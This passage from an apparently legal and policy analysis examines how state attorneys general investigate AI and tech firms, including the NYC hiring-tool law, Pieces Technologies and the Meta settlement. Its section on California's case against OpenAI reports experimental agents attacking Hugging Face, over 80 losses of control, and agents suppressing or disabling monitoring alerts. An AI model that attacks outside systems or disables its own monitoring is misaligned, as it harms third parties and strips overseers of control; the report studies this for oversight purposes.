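The complaint system worked badly too. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. That alone makes the low number of complaints poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, apart from how little applicants could know.

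Part of the explanation is a lack of expertise. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the agency she then led was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. But the agency also did not follow its own enforcement workbook when it judged potential violations, or consult the city's technology office. A lack of legal authority is a less convincing explanation. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, but Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors found it could do so and rarely did.

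The agency accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The limit on resources is a fair reason, but the appeal to missing evidence is circular, because an agency that waits for complaints about an invisible harm will see little evidence of it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that performs these bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account of the audit agrees with DLA Piper's.

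Sam Levine, who once ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. The new division could carry out the checks that the agency told the auditors it would not make. Those checks would test public enforcement much better than the first two years did.

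A state attorney general has advantages that New York City's agency lacked, including experience with discrimination cases and the power to issue civil investigative demands. But Colorado's budget analysts expected their attorney general to handle complaints under the new AI law with existing resources, which is roughly how New York City began.

### Paired tests and data demands

In a paired test, an investigator sends two applicants who match in every relevant way except race, sex or another protected characteristic, and compares the responses. Fair housing groups have used the method for decades. It doesn't require a complaint or the company's cooperation, so it avoids the two main obstacles in New York.

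In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) showed that a similar method works on a large scale. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large companies, or about 770 each. Applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a response. The gap varied widely between companies, and the researchers identified 23 that appeared to discriminate while limiting the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent. An attorney general could use such a list to decide which companies should receive the first demands.

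Many scoring models, unlike chatbots, always give the same application the same score. This makes them easier to test than human recruiters in one respect, because a single pair of applications that differ only in name, age or address can show that the difference affects the score.

An ordinary paired test would probably have missed the main fault alleged at Earnest. If two applicants had the same income, debts and college but different races, the college's default rate would have lowered both scores equally. The alleged harm arose because Black and Hispanic students were more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, and pairing applicants from the same college removes that difference. Paired tests are good at detecting a model that responds to race or to an obvious sign of it, but they can miss a model that relies on a factor distributed unequally between groups.

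A tester who suspects that a particular factor affects lending decisions can change that factor and keep everything else the same. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, did this in *Educational Redlining* (2020), which compared the lender Upstart's loan quotes for borrowers who were identical except for their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method, and a comparison of two colleges cannot show how a model treats a whole population. A result like this could still justify a demand for the lender's data.

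An attorney general can demand a lender's data to settle questions that a test cannot. The office would ask for every application over a period, with the inputs, score, decision and price, much as Earnest must now store them. It would compare approval rates between groups, first overall and then among applicants with similar incomes and debts. If it also had the model, it could remove a suspect input, rescore the same applications and see how the gap changed. If the gap shrank and the model still predicted default almost as well, the lender would struggle to defend the input as necessary.

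Federal rules generally bar lenders from asking student loan applicants about race, so an investigator has to estimate it from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors. The demand must also specify the right evidence. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York City's rules left open how an auditor should get access to a tool, and whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Testing only the tool could miss a recruiter's decision to override it, an option Earnest's underwriters also had. Most importantly, the office needs a reason to choose one company out of thousands, and unless it runs its own tests, it must still wait for a lead.

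### What statistics cannot do when the law requires intent

All these methods measure effects, so they are most useful under a law that prohibits unjustified disparate impact and much less useful under one that requires proof of intent, as the Texas act does.

Courts have sometimes accepted statistics as the main evidence of intent. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that gross statistical disparities alone could, in a proper case, establish an initial case of a pattern of deliberate discrimination. A gap between 60 and 50 percent is not obviously gross. A statute can also provide that a disparity is never sufficient by itself.

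Proof that the company knew of the gap may not be enough either. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs, even though nearly all the veterans were men. The legislature knew the law would exclude many women, but the Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of such an effect, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, so a state court could read a state AI law differently. If the court followed *Feeney*, an attorney general could lose even after proving that a lender's model disadvantaged Black applicants and that the lender knew this but kept the model to save money.

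A paired test helps more here, because if a model lowers a score when only the applicant's race changes, the company must explain why race affects the score. The effect might still be an accident of training, so the attorney general would also want the design documents. For a factor such as a college's default rate, those documents may be the only evidence of purpose, and most will record an innocent one, such as predicting default.

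An intent requirement also gives companies less reason to test their models for bias. A company that never tests creates no record that it knew of a disparity, which makes it easier to deny intent. Massachusetts, by contrast, treated Earnest's failure to test as a violation.

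## Can an attorney general find out what went wrong inside an AI developer?

The best evidence of what a company knew or intended is usually in its own files. An attorney general can obtain these with a civil investigative demand or, in California, a similar investigative subpoena.

### What a demand reaches

A demand can require documents and data, written answers to questions, and testimony under oath. The attorney general's staff write and serve it, and no judge has to approve it beforehand. In an AI case, it could cover safety test results, incident reports, engineers' messages, and logs of what the company's models did.

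An attorney general needs very little evidence to open an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that it isn't. The agency must have authority over the subject, and its request must be reasonably specific and relevant. State courts generally apply a similar test to attorneys general.

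However, a demand can obtain only information that already exists. If a company kept no log of a model's actions, it has none to produce, and an investigator normally cannot use a demand to make it run a new experiment. The office also has to describe what it wants, which is hard when nobody outside the company has heard of the fault.

### How a company can resist

Most companies start by negotiating. Their lawyers ask for more time, a narrower range of dates or a shorter list of employees whose messages the company must search. Much of this is reasonable, because a request for everything on a subject can cover millions of messages.

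A company can also ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand on the grounds that it is too broad, too expensive to answer or outside the office's authority. Under Texas's consumer protection statute, the company must do so within 20 days or by the date the answer is due, whichever comes first. A few companies and organisations have gone to federal court instead. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas from enforcing a demand against Media Matters, a group that monitors the press, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting about X.

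Legal privilege is a more serious obstacle after an accident. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, and a related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. A company that expects to be sued will often hire a law firm to direct its internal investigation, which protects many of the findings under one rule or the other.

In 2018, after the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of Facebook users' data, Facebook had lawyers lead a review of other apps. When Massachusetts demanded the results, Facebook refused to hand over much of what the state wanted. In *Attorney General v. Facebook* (2021), the state's highest court decided that much of the material was lawyers' work for expected litigation, which is usually protected from disclosure. But it found that the state had a substantial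 need for the facts in that material, and sent the case back to a lower court to separate the facts from the lawyers' opinions. The ruling came three years after the state's investigation began.

Trade secrecy is usually a weaker excuse, because it can limit who sees the company's answers but rarely lets the company withhold them from the state. In California, an investigator who leaks private business information obtained by subpoena commits a crime, so a company has less reason to fear that a competitor will learn its methods.

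Delay may be a company's most effective way to resist an investigation. If it answers slowly and incompletely, the attorney general never has a clear refusal to show a judge. Meanwhile, employees leave, newer models replace the one that caused the harm, and the deadline for filing a lawsuit gets closer.

If negotiation fails, the office has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The company must then explain why it should not comply, and the judge can narrow the demand before ordering an answer. In most states, a company that merely fails to answer risks little until that order, but disobeying the order is contempt of court and can lead to fines. California took this step against Facebook in November 2019, about 18 months into a privacy investigation, complaining that the company had not searched the emails of its two top executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg. The investigation had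 not been public until then.

### How private discovery differs

| | Attorney general's demand | Private discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it starts | Before any lawsuit | After a lawsuit, often once the judge has refused to dismiss it |
| What the requester needs | Legal authority and a relevant subject | A plausible claim, usually of harm to the plaintiff |
| Who enforces it | A court, if the office asks | The judge already handling the case |
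| Who sees the answers | Usually only the office, unless it sues | The plaintiff's lawyers, and sometimes the public at trial |

Under the federal rules, discovery can begin once the two sides have met to plan it, but many judges postpone it until they have ruled on a motion to dismiss. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, that ruling came seven months after she sued. Garcia could describe the fault before seeing the company's documents because she had her son's messages, but someone who didn't notice an AI agent entering their computer would have nothing to describe.

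Private plaintiffs who reach discovery have one advantage over an attorney general who has only issued a demand for information, because a judge already knows their case and can set deadlines. An attorney general can get the same advantage by suing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

California's case against OpenAI is the best test so far of these powers against an AI developer. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of experimental agents when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the July dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, as described in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

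| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | The agents' attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
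| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports |
| Early September | California announces a formal investigation |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it publicly three days before the alert on 19 July. By the time of that alert, OpenAI had already written to Hugging Face as a worried customer. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on Hugging Face's servers, but added that OpenAI's own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That may be literally true of the 19 July alert, but it gives a more flattering impression of OpenAI than the timeline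 supports.

Other accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say OpenAI alerted Hugging Face, which had already called the FBI. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies, but did not identify them when asked. In all of these accounts, OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' work until after the attack was over.

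This delay matters because an attorney general cannot learn from a company what the company does not know. If California had served a subpoena on 14 July asking about attacks on other companies, OpenAI could have answered truthfully that it knew of none on Hugging Face.

By mid-June, a month before the attack, a coalition of state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). But the reported topics of New York's subpoena, such as advertising and the protection of minors, concerned ChatGPT, so the answers would have revealed nothing about experimental agents in a test environment.

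### What California asked for and what it received

The states' first joint response was a letter listing 11 categories of material that OpenAI should preserve, including records of any earlier intrusion by its models into other people's computers. The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories warned that a court could punish OpenAI if it lost or destroyed evidence, and demanded that it not retaliate against whistleblowers. The letter was a useful precaution because logs are easy to delete, but it did not require OpenAI to hand anything over. Three weeks later, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

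California was slower, although it probably knew OpenAI better than any other state except perhaps Delaware. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plan to restructure. The inquiry ended in October 2025 with concessions that included a promise to prioritise safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a newsletter item based on reporting by Politico, adds that a binding agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", but it did not serve the subpoena described in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta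 Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) until ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

Bonta sued less than seven weeks after that. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he makes three allegations about what the investigation produced:

- OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
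- It refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.
- It answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which contained "high-level descriptions" of selected incidents.

Nobody has yet tested these allegations in court. If they are accurate, the state had one important number and very little information to help interpret it. That last complaint also points to a weakness in the Texas AI act, which explicitly lets a company answer several of the attorney general's questions with a "high-level description", although the office can ask for more.

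OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement, reported by CNBC, in which OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said it had created a framework for identifying and disclosing further misalignment, meaning cases where models act against their instructions or intended goals. In the reported statement, OpenAI neither disputes the figure of 80 nor explains why it gave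 the state so little information about the individual incidents.

The independent report makes the allegation of stonewalling more plausible. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the attack. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including the models' written reasoning, and arranged conversations with its staff. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, before California had served its subpoena. If the state asked for the same transcripts, OpenAI could hardly argue that collecting them was too much work, since it had already gathered them and shown them to outsiders.

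There are innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in on agreed terms, and they were not preparing to sue. A company facing claims from several states will have its lawyers review every page, and seven weeks is a short time to produce so many documents. But OpenAI also limited METR and Redwood to the week from 7 to 13 July, although it had traced the events behind the attack back to May. A state can set its own dates and demand records of every other incident. The researchers got far more detail through voluntary access than California says it received, but only about the episode OpenAI selected.

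### What the figure of 80 can tell the state

The investigation's total of more than 80 incidents is still useful new information because it suggests a recurring problem, even if most were minor. Before the suit, the public knew only of the attack on Hugging Face and a handful of other cases. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed login details on other services, and that nothing it had found matched the severity or scale of the Hugging Face attack.

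How serious the problem is depends on how OpenAI counted incidents and how many tests it ran. METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one loss of control or as 700. "Losing control" might also include an agent that briefly opened a forbidden file. And 80 incidents in 100 tests would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million.

A useful answer to the subpoena would therefore list each incident with its date, the model involved, the systems the model reached, who noticed the problem and how long that took, and whom OpenAI told. With those details, which a total would not provide, Bonta's office could work out how often OpenAI's own monitoring caught a problem and how often an outsider did. It could also check OpenAI's public assurances against what its staff knew at the time.

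The press revealed at least one further incident, in which agents targeted a wiki. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, but this does not fully address the accusation about executives. Employees willing to talk to a reporter revealed the incident before California served its subpoena.

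Bonta also relies heavily on OpenAI's own publications. He cites its disclosure in early October that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding, in a research report, that more capable models are harder to supervise. This is fair evidence, but a laboratory that looks carefully for losses of control will find more of them than one that doesn't. If its count is then used against it in a lawsuit, its competitors' lawyers will advise them to look less carefully or to publish less of what they find. OpenAI's complaint of being singled out therefore has some force, although no other laboratory's agents are known to have attacked a company on this scale.

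### What the suit adds

Bonta was able to sue without an AI statute by using California's general law on unfair competition and its law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the whole community. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000 per defendant, so the order to change its practices is probably a bigger threat to OpenAI.

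A private plaintiff would have struggled to bring this case. Californians can sue under the unfair competition law only if they lost money or property, and over a public nuisance only if it harmed them differently from the rest of the public. Hugging Face is the obvious candidate to sue, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's July statement that he was grateful for the collaboration. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer and gave Hugging Face access to models for defending its systems. A victim that wants to protect a business relationship may prefer help to damages, but the public still has an interest in what else the agents did. This is one of the stronger arguments for giving an attorney general the power to sue.

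The suit also lets California use discovery, with a judge to rule on each objection, instead of bargaining over a subpoena. In that sense, Bonta sued partly to get the records a state would normally use to decide whether to sue. This is quicker than the 18 months his predecessor spent on Facebook before seeking a court order, but the state has committed itself before knowing how bad the other incidents were. The complaint names eight lawyers under Bonta, including Stacey Schesser, who told legislators in 2019 that 23 staff could prosecute about three privacy cases a year. OpenAI can afford many more lawyers, and eight other states are suing it over harm to ChatGPT's users.

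I think the case is good evidence that an attorney general can extract facts a developer has not published, but also evidence against relying on one to discover the problem. California sued about four months after the attack, far faster than the states that sued over teenagers' deaths. But, like the 15 states that wrote in August, it was following up an attack that the victim had already made public. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, also reports that the state's investigation began after the attack. An attack on OpenAI's own systems, which California also alleges, would have no outside victim to report it. California's law on reporting critical safety incidents might have produced a warning, but it would have gone to a different agency.

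### Pieces Technologies and a number the state could check

Texas's 2024 case against Pieces Technologies raised an easier question, whether the company had advertised its error rate accurately. Its software summarises patients' records for doctors and nurses, and at least four large Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries. A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up, such as a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the patient's record. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had represented its error rate accurately.

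To prove from scratch, with 95 percent confidence, that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, an investigator would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time.

A state enforcing a ban on deception doesn't need to do this. It can ask the company how it defined a severe hallucination, how many summaries it checked, who checked them and how many errors they found. Suppose a company had checked 3,000 summaries and found no severe errors. That would support a claim of less than one severe error per 1,000 summaries, not one per 100,000, and anyone with basic statistical training could see the problem from a few pages of records. Disproving the claim also takes much less checking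 than proving it. At the advertised rate, the chance of finding three or more severe errors in 10,000 summaries is about one in 6,500.

The case ended in an assurance of voluntary compliance with no financial penalty. For five years, when Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell hospitals what kind of data and models it used, what the product is for, its known limitations, and how misuse or an inaccurate summary could harm patients. These disclosures go mainly to customers, and Texas never published an error rate of its own, so patients still cannot tell how accurate the summaries were.

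Texas could focus on a few documents because Pieces had published a precise claim, and hospitals could compare the summaries with their own records. OpenAI's assurances about isolation and oversight were much less precise, and the evidence is spread across logs of experiments that outsiders never saw. California could still borrow from the Texas settlement by seeking a court order or settlement that requires OpenAI to define a loss of control, report how many occur per thousand test runs, and have an independent auditor check the count. Attorneys general would then have a record to examine before a victim contacted the FBI.

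## What do states gain by acting together?

California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers, while some states have only one lawyer for all their privacy work. Small offices therefore usually take on a large company through a multistate, which is an investigation, lawsuit or settlement that several attorneys general run together. The states share the costs, and the company has more to lose. It is less obvious that they discover more together than they would separately.

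### How a multistate works

A multistate investigation usually starts when one or two offices become interested in a company and invite others to join. The offices that do most of the work form an executive committee, which drafts demands for documents, questions witnesses, hires experts and negotiates with the company. The other states comment on drafts, contribute some staff or money, and decide at the end whether to sign. Every state keeps its full authority and sues under its own consumer protection statute, so a joint complaint contains separate claims for each state.

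Many states require the attorney general's office to keep the answers to a civil investigative demand confidential, so offices that want to work together first sign an agreement that lets them exchange documents and legal analysis without losing that protection. The company often has to consent too, and it has a reason to, since it might otherwise have to answer forty separate demands.

States can also help each other in court. In 2023 the coalition investigating Meta was also investigating TikTok, and Tennessee complained that TikTok was not handing over what the state had asked for. Colorado pushed for disclosure in the litigation that followed, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general file lawsuits against Meta* (2023).

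An investigation can outlast the time limit for filing a lawsuit, which is often three to five years. The states and the company may therefore sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while they talk. The states then don't have to sue on incomplete evidence, and the company delays a public lawsuit.

If the company pays, the states negotiate how to divide the money. Population usually matters a lot, and the states that did the most work often get more. A state that dislikes the settlement terms can stay out and sue alone. Companies want to avoid that because they are paying to end litigation, so a larger group can usually demand more. But the terms have to satisfy dozens of attorneys general from both parties, and a state with stricter demands must accept less or leave.

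### How the case against Meta began

The Meta case is the strongest example of what states can achieve together. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, urging him to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. They argued that the company, then called Facebook, had failed to protect children in the past. The investigation began on 18 November, after the *Wall Street Journal* published the internal research that Frances Haugen had copied.

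The attorneys general openly linked the investigation to Meta's own research. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Healey Co-Leads Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021) tied the announcement to "recent reports" of that research, which associated Instagram with depression, eating disorders and suicide. In the North Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Josh Stein Leads Nationwide Instagram Investigation* (2021), Stein said the reporting and the research had deeply disturbed him. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021), Herbert Slatery said of the harm to young people, "Meta's own documents show that." Becker's Behavioral Health's *41 states sue Meta, alleging Facebook, Instagram harm children’s mental health* also describes the investigation as a response to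 a whistleblower's documents.

The states were already concerned in May and had the legal power to act. The leak added evidence that Meta knew about the harm, and their offices had not obtained that evidence by working together.

Eight states led the investigation at first: California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont. North Carolina was also on the executive committee. By 2023 the leaders were Phil Weiser of Colorado, a Democrat, and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, a Republican who had succeeded Slatery. Healey and Stein have since become governors. A single office might have lost interest after a change of attorney general, but this investigation had enough leaders to continue if any one of them left.

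### From 42 plaintiffs to a trial

On 24 October 2023, after investigating for 23 months, 42 attorneys general sued Meta. Thirty-three filed a joint complaint in federal court in California, Florida filed its own federal suit, and seven states and the District of Columbia sued in their own courts. They alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to addict young people, misled the public about the risks, and knowingly collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

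By then, the investigation had gone beyond Haugen's documents. According to the Colorado Attorney General, much of the federal complaint relied on confidential material that was not yet public. The complaint also used documents that former employees had released. This was a real gain in detection, but it came from further investigating a company that a whistleblower had already exposed.

Suing together also exposed the states to Meta's demands for documents from state agencies, such as health departments and governors' offices. Michigan's attorney general estimated that even a narrowed request would cover about 700,000 documents, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan dropped out of lawsuit against Meta* (2026). Michigan left the suit in January 2025. Georgia, Missouri and North Dakota also left, and the remaining 29 states narrowed their complaint.

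Seven months after Michigan left, a federal appeals court ruled that most of the states that had objected did not have to give Meta documents from their state agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Get Documents From States in Child Addiction Case* (2025) reports that the court found the attorneys general did not control other agencies' documents. Pennsylvania lost because its law explicitly gives the attorney general that control, according to MLex's *US states get discovery order blocked in case over social media harm* (2025). The states that stayed had enough lawyers to fight the demand, which a small office suing alone might have had to accept.

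The 29 states wanted one joint trial. In a letter to the court, they argued that the evidence could be presented once for all of them because they were seeking penalties, a change in Meta's conduct and the return of its profits, not compensation for individuals (Top Class Actions, 2025). The trial that opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 covered only California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. It was a bellwether, a test trial whose result helps both sides judge what the remaining claims are worth.

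Former employees again gave important evidence at the trial. Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had worked on child safety at Meta, testified about internal surveys of how often users came across bullying, self-harm and violence. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point' for reining in Big Tech* (2026) reports that this trial and earlier ones in California and New Mexico state courts had made thousands of internal documents public. Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week.

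Other plaintiffs were also putting pressure on Meta. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) was handling the states' suits together with hundreds of others, many of them by individuals and school districts. Thousands of such suits remained after the settlement, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). No one can say how much Meta would have offered the states without private plaintiffs.

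### What the states obtained

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) counts 52 attorneys general in the settlement, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) counts 51, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement needed court approval to take effect.

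Some of the terms require Meta to restrict teenagers further and pay the states more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments.

| Term | Guaranteed | If rivals accept similar terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment over ten years | About $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night-time block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |

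Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours and hide like counts from teenagers. It must ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts. Meta must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy.

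The arrangement with rivals gives the attorneys general a financial incentive of about $5 billion to pursue TikTok, YouTube and Snap. It also suits Meta, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram could otherwise switch to TikTok. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures on the day it settled. The arrangement could spread the restrictions faster than separate lawsuits would, but it also gives the states a financial interest in getting rivals to accept Meta's terms, even if different terms would suit the rivals' products better.

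Press reports, such as the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026), often give the total as $18 billion. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains that this figure includes a separate agreement with Texas. The difference between the two totals implies a little under $1 billion for Texas. Both include the $5 billion that Meta will owe only if its rivals join.

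California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or about 12 percent of the multistate money. It has roughly 14 percent of the participating population, so smaller states probably get somewhat more per person, even though California helped lead the investigation and the trial. The four states that dropped out of the federal suit all joined the settlement, so they will get a share of the money without having taken part in the last year and a half of the litigation.

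Small offices could also hire help. The law firm Edelson (2026) represented the District of Columbia, New Hampshire, Puerto Rico, Utah and Vermont.

### The auditor and the six offices

The settlement may make future harms at Meta easier to detect. Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal messages. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

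An auditor with the raw data could find faults that no parent or teenager would recognise. For example, Meta's age checks might classify 15-year-olds as adults more often in one ethnic group than in another. The misclassified teenagers would lose their protections without knowing why, but the auditor could measure the error rate for each group.

However, the committee can include no more than six offices, so the others will depend on its members to notice and act on problems. The audit reports also appear to be confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent checking is important but that the public is unlikely to see the actual data. Researchers, parents and private plaintiffs will therefore learn less from the audits than they did from the trials.

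### Critics and the cost of waiting

Many advocates welcomed the settlement but thought it left the main problem unsolved. Béjar warned parents not to treat it as an "all clear". Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that it does not address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, although the attorneys general had criticised it when they sued in 2023. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, said the settlement relied too much on parents and too little on changing algorithms that keep children on the platforms. EPIC wanted more done about the data practices behind those algorithms.

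Two attorneys general also objected. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that James Uthmeier of Florida called the money "peanuts", and puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. Raúl Torrez of New Mexico said the deal lacks child protections that his state had already won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026). Neither state is on California's list of participants.

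Calvert (2026) defends the deal in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, pointing out that every settlement is a compromise and rarely satisfies advocacy groups. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the states got a framework for teenagers' safety that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require. That is a substantial achievement, because courts have blocked several state laws on minors' use of social media as violations of free speech, and a company that agrees to restrictions is unlikely to challenge them.

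But it took about five years to get from the first inquiry to the first change that the states could enforce. The states settled four years and nine months after they announced the investigation, and California expected the first changes some months later. A child who was 13 in November 2021 was 17 or 18 when Meta settled, and will therefore get little or no benefit from the new limits. Meta made some voluntary changes in the meantime, including more restrictive accounts for teenagers in 2024, and the investigation may have encouraged those changes.

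New Mexico's case against Meta allows a rough comparison between suing alone and suing as a group. New Mexico sued six weeks after the multistate group and had a verdict by March 2026, five months before the group's trial began. The jury's $375 million in penalties comes to about $175 per resident, while the guaranteed part of the multistate settlement comes to about $42. These figures overstate New Mexico's advantage because Meta said it would appeal, a risk that a settlement avoids. New Mexico may also have chosen its case because it was unusually strong. Still, a small state with good evidence of its own can do better than the group, at least for a while. For states without such evidence, joining the group was probably the only realistic way to get anything from Meta.

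### Joint letters

A joint letter is much cheaper because one or two offices draft it, the others read and sign it, and the states don't need to agree on a budget. The letter can't force a company to act, but a company that ignores it will have a harder time claiming later that it didn't know about the problem.

The 2025 letter from 44 attorneys general to a dozen AI companies followed Reuters' publication of Meta's chatbot rules. Four days after the letter, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of suicide and self-harm. A US senator had already opened an inquiry and the press coverage was bad, so the letter was at most part of the reason. The effect of the 2021 letter about an Instagram for children is also uncertain. Facebook paused that project in September 2021, four months after the letter but only about two weeks after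 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the company's research.

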